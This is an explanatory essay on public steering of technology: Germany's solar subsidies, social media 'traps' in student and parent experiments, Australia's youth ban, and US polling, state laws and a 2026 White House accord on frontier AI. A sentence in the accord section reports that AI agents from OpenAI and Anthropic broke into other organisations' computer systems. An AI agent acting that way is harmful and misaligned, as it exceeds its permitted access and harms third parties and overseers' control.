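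The policy began in the 1990s, when activists in Aachen persuaded their city to make its utility pay solar owners enough to cover their costs. Other towns copied the scheme. Hans-Josef Fell, a Green who had promoted a similar scheme in Hammelburg, Bavaria, and Hermann Scheer, a Social Democrat, helped write the idea into national law after their parties took power in 1998. The conservatives opposed the law but kept it when they returned to government, by which time many farmers and homeowners were earning money from it. In polls for an information agency partly funded by the renewable energy industry, more than nine in ten Germans regularly said that expanding renewable energy was important.

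Those polls did not require people to pay for the expansion, but the surcharge did. In 2004 the environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, said that supporting renewables would cost an average household about €1 a month, the price of a scoop of ice cream. By 2017 the surcharge was 6.88 cents per kilowatt-hour. A household using 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year paid about €24 a month in surcharge, including tax. Roughly €10 of that was for solar power, and most of the rest was for wind and biogas.

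The cost grew so much because the price of panels fell faster than the guaranteed price for electricity. Solar power became very profitable, and Germans installed more than 7 gigawatts in each year from 2010 to 2012. The economist Manuel Frondel and colleagues, critics of the policy, estimated in 2010 that panels installed during its first decade would cost consumers more than €50 billion above the market price of the electricity. The burden was also uneven, since many energy-intensive factories were largely exempt, and tenants paid the surcharge while homeowners could collect the guaranteed price. The government moved the cost from bills to the federal budget in 2022. Germans had complained about the surcharge for years, but no government abandoned the expansion of solar power.

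### German buyers and Chinese factories

Solar panels became more than 90% cheaper between 2000 and 2020, but German demand did not lower prices steadily. Between about 2004 and 2008, prices hardly fell because buyers in Germany and Spain wanted more panels than the supply of purified silicon allowed. High silicon prices then attracted investment in new factories, and panel prices collapsed after 2008.

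Many of the new factories were in China, where local governments offered manufacturers land and tax breaks and state banks lent to them on easy terms. In the 2000s Chinese manufacturers exported almost everything they made, much of it to Germany. The German company Q-Cells, once the world's largest maker of solar cells, became insolvent in 2012. By 2022 China had more than 80% of world capacity at every main stage of panel manufacturing.

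No study cleanly separates the German contribution from the Chinese one. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik (2018) attributed about 60% of the fall in panel costs between 1980 and 2012 to policies that enlarged the market, but they counted such policies in all countries. Todd Gerarden (2023) estimated that subsidies for buyers raised worldwide installation by 49% between 2010 and 2015, before counting the innovation they encouraged. He also found that one country's subsidy increased the use of solar power elsewhere, because manufacturers sell the improved panels everywhere. In China, Ignacio Banares-Sanchez and colleagues found that cities that subsidised solar production and research gained more output and patents.

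At the end of 2010 the world had about 40 gigawatts of solar panels, 18 of them in Germany. The German panels accounted for slightly less than one doubling of the total. If costs fall by 20% with each doubling, as learning curves for solar panels suggest, a rough estimate of Germany's direct effect is that panels in 2010 would have cost about 20% more without German demand. That is probably too low, because Spain, Italy and others copied the German law, and because Chinese firms built factories in the expectation of further German orders. But other buyers would have taken some of the panels if Germany had not. Most plausibly, German demand brought cheap solar power forward by several years, and Chinese policy did more to lower prices after 2010.

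California's votes for stem cell funding and Germany's solar law both succeeded to some degree by the test for redirecting a technology, since activity rose after a public decision. The German law had a much larger effect. Solar panels are identical products that factories can make by the million, whereas each stem cell therapy needs its own research and trials.

### Advancing protective technologies first

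In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a more ambitious use of steering, which he called differential technological development. It means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up useful ones, above all those that protect people from other technologies. For example, a government would fund vaccines and germ sensors while trying to delay biological weapons. Bostrom thought people probably could not prevent a technology with large commercial potential, but could influence the order in which technologies arrive.

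Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, supports the idea but thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. Like a lock, a ban can be worth having even if it won't stop the most determined people. Nielsen's main worry is that people disagree about which technologies are protective. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that has one may feel safer launching a first strike. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, among the technologies worth hastening, because it could help with other dangers. Nielsen suspects that few people would include it now.

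Nielsen also explains why markets provide some kinds of safety and not others. After several crashes of the Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer planes, because passengers could see the danger and refuse to fly. Buyers put much less pressure on a firm whose product harms strangers or does its damage decades later. This is close to Acemoglu's argument about pollution, and it implies that somebody other than the customer must pay for protection against these harms.

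California and Germany show that voters will sometimes pay for a technology for decades before it is profitable, but neither case shows that voters can delay a dangerous one. Solar power supports Drago's point that public money can create a substitute, because it does the same job as coal and can take coal's customers, though the world still burned a record amount of coal in 2024. Many protective technologies lack this advantage. A better vaccine does not replace whatever a weapons laboratory is making, so the laboratory may carry on as before.

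Publicly funded technologies can also take a long time to produce results. Solar power took more than a decade of heavy subsidies to become cheap, and CIRM waited 21 years for its first approved therapy. Governments can get results much faster when the basic research exists and people can already see the danger. In 2020 they ordered COVID-19 vaccines before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work, and the first were in use within a year, but scientists had been studying the underlying methods for decades.

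German electricity users paid for solar panels that became cheaper for the whole world, and Californian taxpayers are repaying bonds for treatments that anyone may use. Since the benefits are shared, every country would prefer another to go first. Germany went ahead partly because its politicians expected an export industry, which it largely lost to China. Nielsen suggests safety taxes on dangerous technologies, which would discourage them and raise money for protection. These taxes would be fairer than a surcharge on households, but a government would first have to decide which technologies to tax and by how much, and developers could move to a country without the tax.

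Switzerland offers a small current example in AI. In September 2025 two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model. Anyone can inspect and use its code, training methods and weights (the numbers that training produces). Schneier and Sanders, in *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, call it the best example of AI development in the democratic public interest and say its developers used only data licensed for AI. The developers themselves claim only that they used public data and left out websites that had asked AI companies not to collect their pages.

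Apertus is more an alternative way of making AI than a protection against it, and Swiss voters did not choose it in a referendum. It was well behind the leading commercial models when it was released. The research programme behind it had received time on a public supercomputer and about 20 million francs, which is less than the German surcharge raised every day in 2017.

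## Social media and chatbots: using what one would rather not exist

Unlike German solar power, social media has never needed subsidies to attract users. By late 2025 it had 5.24 billion users, and a typical user spent more than two hours a day on it. Yet in one survey of young adults, nearly half wished that nobody had invented several of the most popular platforms.

A product market trap is a market in which people use a product because others do, though they would prefer that it did not exist. For example, someone who leaves Instagram while all their friends stay may miss news and invitations, and be worse off than if Instagram did not exist. Economists usually treat voluntary use as evidence of benefit, but in such a market it may show only that people are better off using the product than going without it while others use it. Navigation apps are different, because someone who ignores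 them is about as well off as before they existed.

Suppose that, for one person, a world without the product has a value of 0, using the product when others use it has a value of U, and not using it when others do has a value of N. The person uses the product if U is greater than N, but would prefer that it did not exist if U is below 0. Both are true in a trap, where N < U < 0. User numbers show only that U is greater than N, so they look the same whether U is 50 and N is 0, or U is −20 and N is −70. A company can therefore gain users by lowering N instead of raising U. TikTok, for example, hides the comments on its videos from people who have no account.

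### The price of quitting alone

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked for such a trap in experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. Each student first made a series of choices that showed how much they would need to be paid to stay off TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. The researchers said they would pick one student at each university, draw an amount at random, and offer it to that student only if their earlier answers showed they would accept it. Students who exaggerated the amount they needed could therefore lose the payment but could not raise it.

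In the second step, students named their price again, on the understanding that the researchers would also offer all the other participating students at their university money to quit. In the third, they chose between leaving things as they were and switching the platform off for all participating students, themselves included. They could ask for money to accept the shutdown or give up money to get it. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy brief by the same researchers, gives these averages for current users:

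| For four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to quit when the researchers also ask the others to | $39 | $37 |
| Amount users would pay to switch it off for everyone | $24 | $6 |

A student whose answers match the TikTok averages would pay $24 to remove TikTok from campus, so U is −24. The student would have to be paid $55 to quit alone, so N is $55 lower, at −79. Using TikTok is bad for the student, but being the only one without it would be more than three times as bad, so the student keeps using it.

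Even with others quitting, the average TikTok user still wanted to be paid $39 to stay off (second row). Users who agreed to leave together would therefore be tempted to return, like the two developers in the race example, so a voluntary pact would probably not hold without enforcement.

Users differed widely around the averages. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform's existence. In the 2024 version of the paper, the median Instagram user valued Instagram's existence at plus $10. So the typical Instagram user in the experiment was not in a trap, although a large minority were.

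### How far to trust the result

The third step provides the main evidence for a trap, but it is also the least reliable. The researchers promised to consider a campus-wide shutdown only if they recruited two-thirds of a university's students, and they never recruited that many. Many students in the Instagram experiment took the question seriously, since on average they put the chance of reaching that number at 45%. But nobody paid to remove a platform or lived through a month without it, and the researchers concede that their approach came close to deception.

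Students are also heavier users of social media than most people, and those who took part were not typical even of students. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to join, and many of those who refused cited privacy. Among Instagram users, 57% of those who took part said they would prefer a world without the platform, compared with 39% of those who refused. A four-week break from a platform is also easier to welcome than its permanent loss.

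The answers also depended on the question. When the researchers asked students whether they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok, only 33% of its users said yes, though 60% had put a negative value on it. For Instagram, more users said yes (57%) than had given it a negative value (46%). The trap probably exists for many students, but its size is uncertain.

Students might also have paid for a shutdown because they dislike technology companies or because the wording nudged them to. To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment with navigation apps such as Google Maps. Users put a clearly positive value on the apps' existence, and only 5% would prefer a world without them, so the wording alone does not produce negative answers. But the apps' value also fell between the first and third steps, although less than Instagram's did. Since few people fear missing out on a navigation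 app, part of the fall for social media may come from a general dislike of big technology companies or of other people's phone use.

Fear of missing out was the most common reason that users gave for staying on platforms they would prefer did not exist. Among these users, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok mentioned it, and 33% on TikTok mentioned addiction. Some of the researchers have since founded Nomo, a company that helps groups take breaks from social media together, so they have a commercial interest in the idea that users are trapped.

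### Parents buying AI study tools

Parents face similar pressure over AI. For *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues asked 993 American parents of teenagers to state the most money they would give up for a three-month premium chatbot subscription, worth $60, for their child's education. They answered for scenarios where 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of teenagers in their state used AI. One in 100 parents then received either the subscription or cash, depending on their answers. The average amount was about $11 higher at 80% than at 20%, an increase of more than 60%.

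Parents might have taken wide use as a sign of quality. To check, the researchers told some parents in another group that 40% of teenagers in their state used AI, and told the others 80%. The higher figure did not significantly change how good those parents thought the product was, which makes worry about falling behind the likelier explanation.

All the parents in the main experiment read that AI helps with writing and language tasks. About half, chosen at random, also read a warning that high school students in a field experiment who had studied with AI scored nearly 20% lower in quantitative reasoning when tested without it. On average, these parents had expected AI to improve such skills, but after the warning they expected it to damage them. Even so, the warning lowered the amount they would pay by only 36 cents, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

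The warning did raise the share of them who would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI tools, from 44% to 57%. This large shift in opinion would have shown up in a poll but not in a company's sales. The two responses are consistent because the warning made AI in schools look worse without changing what a child would lose by being the only one to go without it.

This experiment also has weaknesses. About half of the parents who tried it failed a question about how the offer worked and could not continue. The others saw all four levels of use side by side, which may have encouraged them to name rising amounts. They gave up nothing by saying yes to a ban. When parents who wanted a ban explained why they let their own child use AI, the most common reason was social pressure, but only 20% gave it. Others said, for instance, that they limited the use or that it was not for schoolwork.

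Such parents could also support rules other than a ban. The study behind the warning tested an AI tutor that guided students through problems instead of giving them solutions, and found little or no harm to their later results. A school could require tools of that kind for everyone.

### What users would accept to give up chatbots

*What is Generative AI Worth?*, a Stanford study by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), gives a much more favourable picture of AI. The researchers asked American users of AI whether they would give up all such tools for a month for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. From the answers, they estimated that the average user would need $98 in July 2025 and $124.50 in March 2026. Across 115 million users, the second figure comes to $172 billion a year, far more than AI companies earn from consumers.

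The median is much lower, at about $3.40 in 2025 and $11.40 in 2026, which means that half of users would give up every chatbot for a month for those amounts or less. The mean is higher because a minority value the tools very highly. About 12% refused even $500, and counted at $500 each, they contribute $60 to the mean, nearly half of the total. The mean is the right figure for adding up the value to all users, but the median better describes a typical user. Both are based on hypothetical offers.

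Neither figure can show whether users are in a trap. The Stanford question resembles the first step of the TikTok experiment, in which one person quits while everyone else continues. It measures the gap between U and N rather than U itself. Someone who asks for $55 may be $55 better off because chatbots exist, or may be like the TikTok student who asks for the same amount but would pay for the product not to exist.

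The rise since 2025 is ambiguous for the same reason. Chatbots improved a great deal, but the share of American adults using them also grew, from 48% to 56% by the researchers' figures, which may have made them harder to do without. Almost half of the users surveyed in 2026 used AI for work, and a worker who stops may fall behind colleagues. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that they left out harms and benefits to other people. To look for a trap, researchers would have to ask how much money users would accept, or pay, for everybody to lose access at once.

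People who use chatbots might not wish that chatbots didn't exist. They most often use them to look for information, which is more like using a map than keeping up with friends. The parents' experiment suggests that the danger is greatest where people compete, as in schools.

Widespread use could also leave everyone worse off by lowering the quality of AI itself. Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, built a mathematical model in which AI gets worse as more of its own output enters its training data. Pairs of people share the benefit of joint work, and each person can work, let AI do their part, or do nothing. With one set of values from the paper, everyone works if there is no AI, and each person's payoff is 2.5. When AI is available, people switch to it to save effort until half of them use it, and each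 person's payoff falls to 2.25.

The model contains no data, and its key assumption has not held for AI so far, since chatbots have become much better while their use has spread. But the model does show that a trap can arise even if nobody fears missing out.

### Australia's age limit

If people stay on a platform mainly because others do, a tax on each user may not get them to leave. A student who would need $55 to quit TikTok while others stay will pay a $20 tax and remain. Donaldson's *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* describes a theoretical study by Robert Akerlof, Richard Holden and DJ Thornton that reaches this conclusion. A tax that matches the harm one user does to others may be too small to break up an established network, because one person's departure hardly changes its size. A ban, or a tax high enough to make most users leave, could work.

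Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required the main social media platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent anyone under 16 from having an account. Children and parents face no penalty. In a YouGov poll shortly before Parliament passed the law in late 2024, 77% of Australians supported the age limit.

Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s seemed to work at first. eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*, a statement by the online safety regulator, covers only the first half of December 2025. But 4.7 million is more than two accounts for every Australian aged 10 to 15, so many were probably duplicates or unused. eSafety's *Early days, early insights*, the first report from a two-year study of more than 4,000 children and families, found much smaller changes after three months. The share of under-16s with an account fell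 from 52.4% to 42.1%, and the share using social media, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%.

Other researchers found much the same. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) describes a *British Medical Journal* study of 408 adolescents, which found that more than 85% of under-16s were still using restricted platforms three months into the ban. About two-thirds of the adolescents had encountered an age check, but often it only asked them to state their age or supply a photo. Between 15% and 19% had used a fake account. In The Queenslander's *‘I went from 15 to 53’* (2026), a 15-year-old says she got back onto Instagram by scanning her mother's ID.

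According to eSafety, the share of children who felt they were missing out by not having social media fell from 43.3% to 36.3%, and parents reported feeling less pressure. This is one hint of the effect a collective rule should have, but the evidence is weak because the law covered the whole country at once and left no comparison group. Children may also have become less willing to admit to using social media, in which case use fell even less than the surveys suggest.

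The early results are therefore little evidence of what would happen if most children left. Four in five still use the platforms, so a child who obeys the law gives up nearly as much as one who quit alone before it. iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* reports that the government compared the limit to a minimum drinking age. But a drinking age can protect the teenagers who obey it even if many others do not, whereas an age limit on social media can end a trap only if most of a child's friends also obey it.

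Enforcement is difficult partly because the companies that must carry out the law lose users by doing so. European supermarkets, by contrast, protected their sales by keeping GM ingredients off their shelves. By December 2026 the regulator was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. It had issued only one fine, of A$364,000, to TikTok for allegedly withholding documents. The maximum fine for failing to keep children off a platform is A$109.2 million, according to The Queenslander.

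Other governments began to follow before the results were known. By June 2026 Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye were all moving towards similar laws, Xinhua reported. Australia's parliament has meanwhile passed a second law, which from November 2027 will require online services to protect children from some kinds of harmful content and to let users turn off algorithmic feeds. The 15-year-old's friend, who is also still on Instagram, said she would probably leave her feed on because it showed her clothes, recipes and funny videos.

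Collective rules are easier to enforce in a school, where teachers can see who has a phone. By early 2026, 34 American states and the District of Columbia had banned or restricted phones in schools. A similar rule for chatbots would be harder to enforce, because pupils do much of their work at home, where teachers cannot see what they use.

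## Frontier AI: majorities for slowing down and a race that continued

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most of the leading companies building them are American, and about two-thirds of American adults think AI is developing too fast. The companies have still released stronger models every few months since 2023.

### What people say about the pace of AI

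In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026, 64% said that AI was developing too fast. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. Majorities in both parties gave this answer, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.

Other pollsters got much the same result with slightly different questions. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) included a "not sure" option, which 16% chose. YouGov (2026) asked twice within a month. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports a poll of registered voters about the use of AI rather than its development.

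| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May 2026 | 71% | not given | 2% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June 2026 | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% |
| Fox News, registered voters | 60% | 30% | 6% |

Wording makes more difference when pollsters ask how people feel about AI in general. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each. But many people choose a middle answer if there is one. In Pew's version, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the option in between. The gap can also vary within one survey. In Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), 44% of Americans called AI a bad thing and 35% a good thing, but when asked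 about its impact on the world, 49% said it was negative and only 18% positive.

Americans are more pessimistic about AI than most. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* found that 35% of them called AI's effect on society today negative and 10% called it positive, while a majority called it mixed. A 2026 Ipsos survey of 32 countries found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Lack of experience does not explain the nervousness, since Gallup found more fear for the future in wealthy countries where many people use AI every day, as Gault (2026) reports in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*.

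*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports an experiment that, unlike the questions above, asked people to choose between different kinds of regulation. In December 2025, 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States saw pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals and picked one from each pair. The proposals aimed at either safety or innovation, left control to either governments or companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random to measure how much each one affected the choice.

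Safety made the largest difference. People chose proposals that aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those that aimed at innovation about 44%, a difference of 12 percentage points. The preferences for government over company control and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as strong. Safety mattered most to people in Britain, Germany and the United States and less to those in India. In China the difference was too small to be statistically significant.

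A 56–44 split is a clear preference but not an overwhelming one, and large minorities chose innovation. The wealthiest and best-educated respondents in professional or managerial jobs, who probably have the most influence on policy, cared less about safety than others. Americans were no keener on international rules than on national ones, and the Chinese preferred national rules. This weakens the hope that public opinion in the two leading countries will push them towards a treaty.

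### How firm the opinions are

Some poll questions make caution sound as if it has no drawbacks. AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* reports that 77% of adults in a 2025 Axios Harris survey wanted companies to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time", wording that pairs slowness with a result few people would oppose. A smaller majority, 55%, said yes when a Reuters/Ipsos poll asked in September 2026 whether slowing AI development would be good, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). That is nine points below the share who told AP-NORC a few days later that AI was developing too fast. Some people may think AI is moving too fast but doubt that slowing it down would help.

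The most common objection to slowing down is that China would overtake the United States. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Donald Trump has opposed a slowdown for this reason. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half of adults said competing with China should be a high priority for the government's AI policy, while about eight in ten said the same about keeping AI under human control. Most also gave high priority to economic growth.

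People could call all of these important without choosing between them. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants America to lead in AI, came closer to asking for a choice in a 2025 survey. In that survey, 80% wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, but 79% also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many Americans evidently want both to slow down and to stay ahead, which is possible only if the lead is large or China slows down too.

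In August 2025, the Program for Public Consultation (2025) found that 30% of Americans had read or heard a lot about recent developments in AI, while 31% had heard little or nothing. AI became more prominent in the 2026 election campaign, partly because of data centres, but voters had no obvious way to express a view on the pace of its development. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Only 31% approved of how Trump was handling it. Politicians risk little by ignoring a majority whose members don't think the other party would do better.

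Opinions have also changed over time. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* describes annual surveys by Bentley University and Gallup in which attitudes improved for two years and then worsened. The share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year. This trend could reverse again, as Swedish opinion on nuclear power did. But many polls with different questions and samples have now found a majority for slowing down, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of wording. It is much less certain how much people would give up to slow AI down.

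### Discovery, money and demand

AI researchers have sometimes been frank about the pull of discovery. In 2015 a New Yorker reporter heard Nick Bostrom ask Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, why he continued research that he expected governments to misuse. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers.

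Founders of AI companies have more often talked about who should develop AI first. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk, in an email that later came out in a lawsuit, that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if so, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They and others founded OpenAI that December. In 2021 a group that had left OpenAI, partly over safety, founded Anthropic. Musk founded xAI in 2023. Each company presented itself as a better or safer alternative to the existing ones, but also added a competitor to the race.

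Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he went into AI hoping to speed up medical research and soon came to worry about the risks. He decided that these depend heavily on who builds AI and how, so a careful company could make the whole industry safer by setting an example. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then nearly always take more interest in it. This would be an example of prestige encouraging caution, though the only evidence he offers is his own account.

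Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback, because being in the lead gives Anthropic more influence over others but also speeds up the field. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) illustrated the choice with hypothetical numbers. Suppose someone at Anthropic thinks there is an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI first, and a 60% chance if a rival does. By that estimate, stopping alone lowers the chance to 60%. But every company that trusts itself more than its rivals can reason the same way, and they can't all be right.

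The companies also stand to make a great deal of money. OpenAI's revenue rose from about $4 billion in 2024 to about $13 billion in 2025. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that a leaked Anthropic prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and also warned investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Altman said the company would put off going public until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he thought public shareholders would make caution harder.

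Consumer demand has grown too, and more than a billion people now use AI. In the United States, the share of adults who never used it in everyday life fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans were using AI more while thinking worse of it.

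Heavy users of AI are less pessimistic about it than non-users, but more of them expect a negative effect on the country than a positive one. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 34% of heavy users expected a negative effect and 23% a positive one, compared with 46% and 11% of non-users. In Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026), 40% expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, but only 31% expected it to be bad for them personally. Someone who expects AI to be worse for society than for themselves can reasonably subscribe to a chatbot and still say that AI is moving too fast.

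### Appeals for a pause

The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter in March 2023, a week or two after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks. A survey of Americans soon afterwards by the research group Rethink Priorities found 51% in favour of a pause and 25% against.

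No laboratory announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5, but he presented this as the company's existing plan and criticised the letter. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. Musk had already registered xAI when he signed the letter. The letter drew attention to the subject and probably helped prompt the voluntary safety promises companies made at the White House that July and the first international summit on AI safety, held in Britain in November. Both dealt with testing and security, and neither restricted what companies could train.

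The institute published a much shorter statement in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. More than 100,000 people signed, including Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. The institute also published a poll of 2,000 American adults in which 64% thought superhuman AI should be developed only once it was proven safe, or never. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation.

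The statement was unusual because it made public consent a condition. But it did not say how anyone would measure consent or who would enforce the ban, and the leading companies carried on as before. Opponents of GM food could press supermarkets to stop selling it, because supermarkets could lose customers if they refused. Appeals like this statement lack that leverage. The signatories could only ask the companies to give up a lead, and they did nothing to reassure each company that the others would do the same.

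### State laws

A law can provide some of that reassurance because it also binds rivals. In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The bill would have required their developers to write a safety plan, have outsiders audit it and be able to shut the model down. The state could have sued a developer whose negligence led to a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

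Both sides claimed public support. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, ran three polls in California in the summer of 2024 and found support for the bill of between 59% and 70%. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, commissioned a poll that found 28% in support and 46% against, with a question that emphasised the burden on business. Few people knew much about the bill, so many respondents were probably reacting to the pollster's description of it.

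OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic wrote that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that it regulated models based on their size instead of how people used them, and could give the public a false sense of security. He then asked a group of academics to suggest an alternative.

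Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which drew on their report. It requires developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days and protects employees who report dangers. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law took effect in January 2026. It does not require developers to be able to shut a model down, and it creates no special liability for catastrophes.

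SB 53 changed developers' conduct less than it might seem, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had already published safety plans. But companies had been free to abandon or ignore their plans, and under the new law outsiders could treat those published promises as legal duties. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own plan required. OpenAI denied this and said the group had misread the plan.

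New York weakened its RAISE Act after legislators passed it. The version passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, and in December she signed the bill on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. The law kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's, and created an office to oversee developers. It takes effect in January 2027.

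The state laws have generally imposed conditions on frontier AI without delaying it. Developers may train models of any power, at any speed, if they publish their plans and report their accidents. This falls well short of what most people say they want. In the survey reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 65% of Americans, including majorities of both parties, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

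### The attempt to override the states

Technology companies argued that fifty different sets of rules would slow American AI, and asked Congress to override state laws. In the spring of 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a budget bill. In July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to add a similar ban to a defence bill failed that autumn.

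These are probably the clearest victories for public opinion in American AI policy. Polls showed voters opposed the ban by about three to one. Republican governors, state attorneys general and children's safety groups also objected. Many of the laws they wanted to protect dealt with deepfakes or chatbots for children rather than frontier models, so the coalition preserved the states' power to regulate frontier AI largely as a side effect.

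In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states with burdensome rules. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and California's law was still in force a year later. But the threat gave governors another reason to prefer mild laws, and Hochul signed the weakened RAISE Act about a week later.

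Both sides have spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political group funded mainly by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who want light national rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. The Straits Times reports that Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. Meta planned to spend about $65 million on state elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

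It is hard to tell what this money achieved, because legislators who oppose regulation attract donations from people who agree with them. Both state bills were weakened before most of it was spent, when the companies were relying on ordinary lobbying and the threat to move elsewhere. The donors do seem to have expected elections to matter, since a company that believed politics could not affect AI would have little reason to spend millions on it.

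### The White House accord

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems. On 29 September, five weeks before the midterm elections, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia.

Basu writes that the one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. The companies also promised to try to keep their AI from getting into technical systems in unintended ways. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, stresses that the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it set no fines and no limit on training. On the same day, he repeated his support for building data centres rapidly.

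The signatories disagreed about what the accord meant. Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The text mentions future "laws or regulations", which is compatible with both interpretations.

Some changes in conduct followed. Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Several already had safety teams, and Anthropic had promised before the accord to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access that employees have, so the accord will probably change most at the companies that had done least. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, which ended nine days before the signing, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Public worry seems to have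 contributed to the accord, since the administration was under pressure over AI before an election. But the break-ins came first, and without them public worry might not have produced an accord.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

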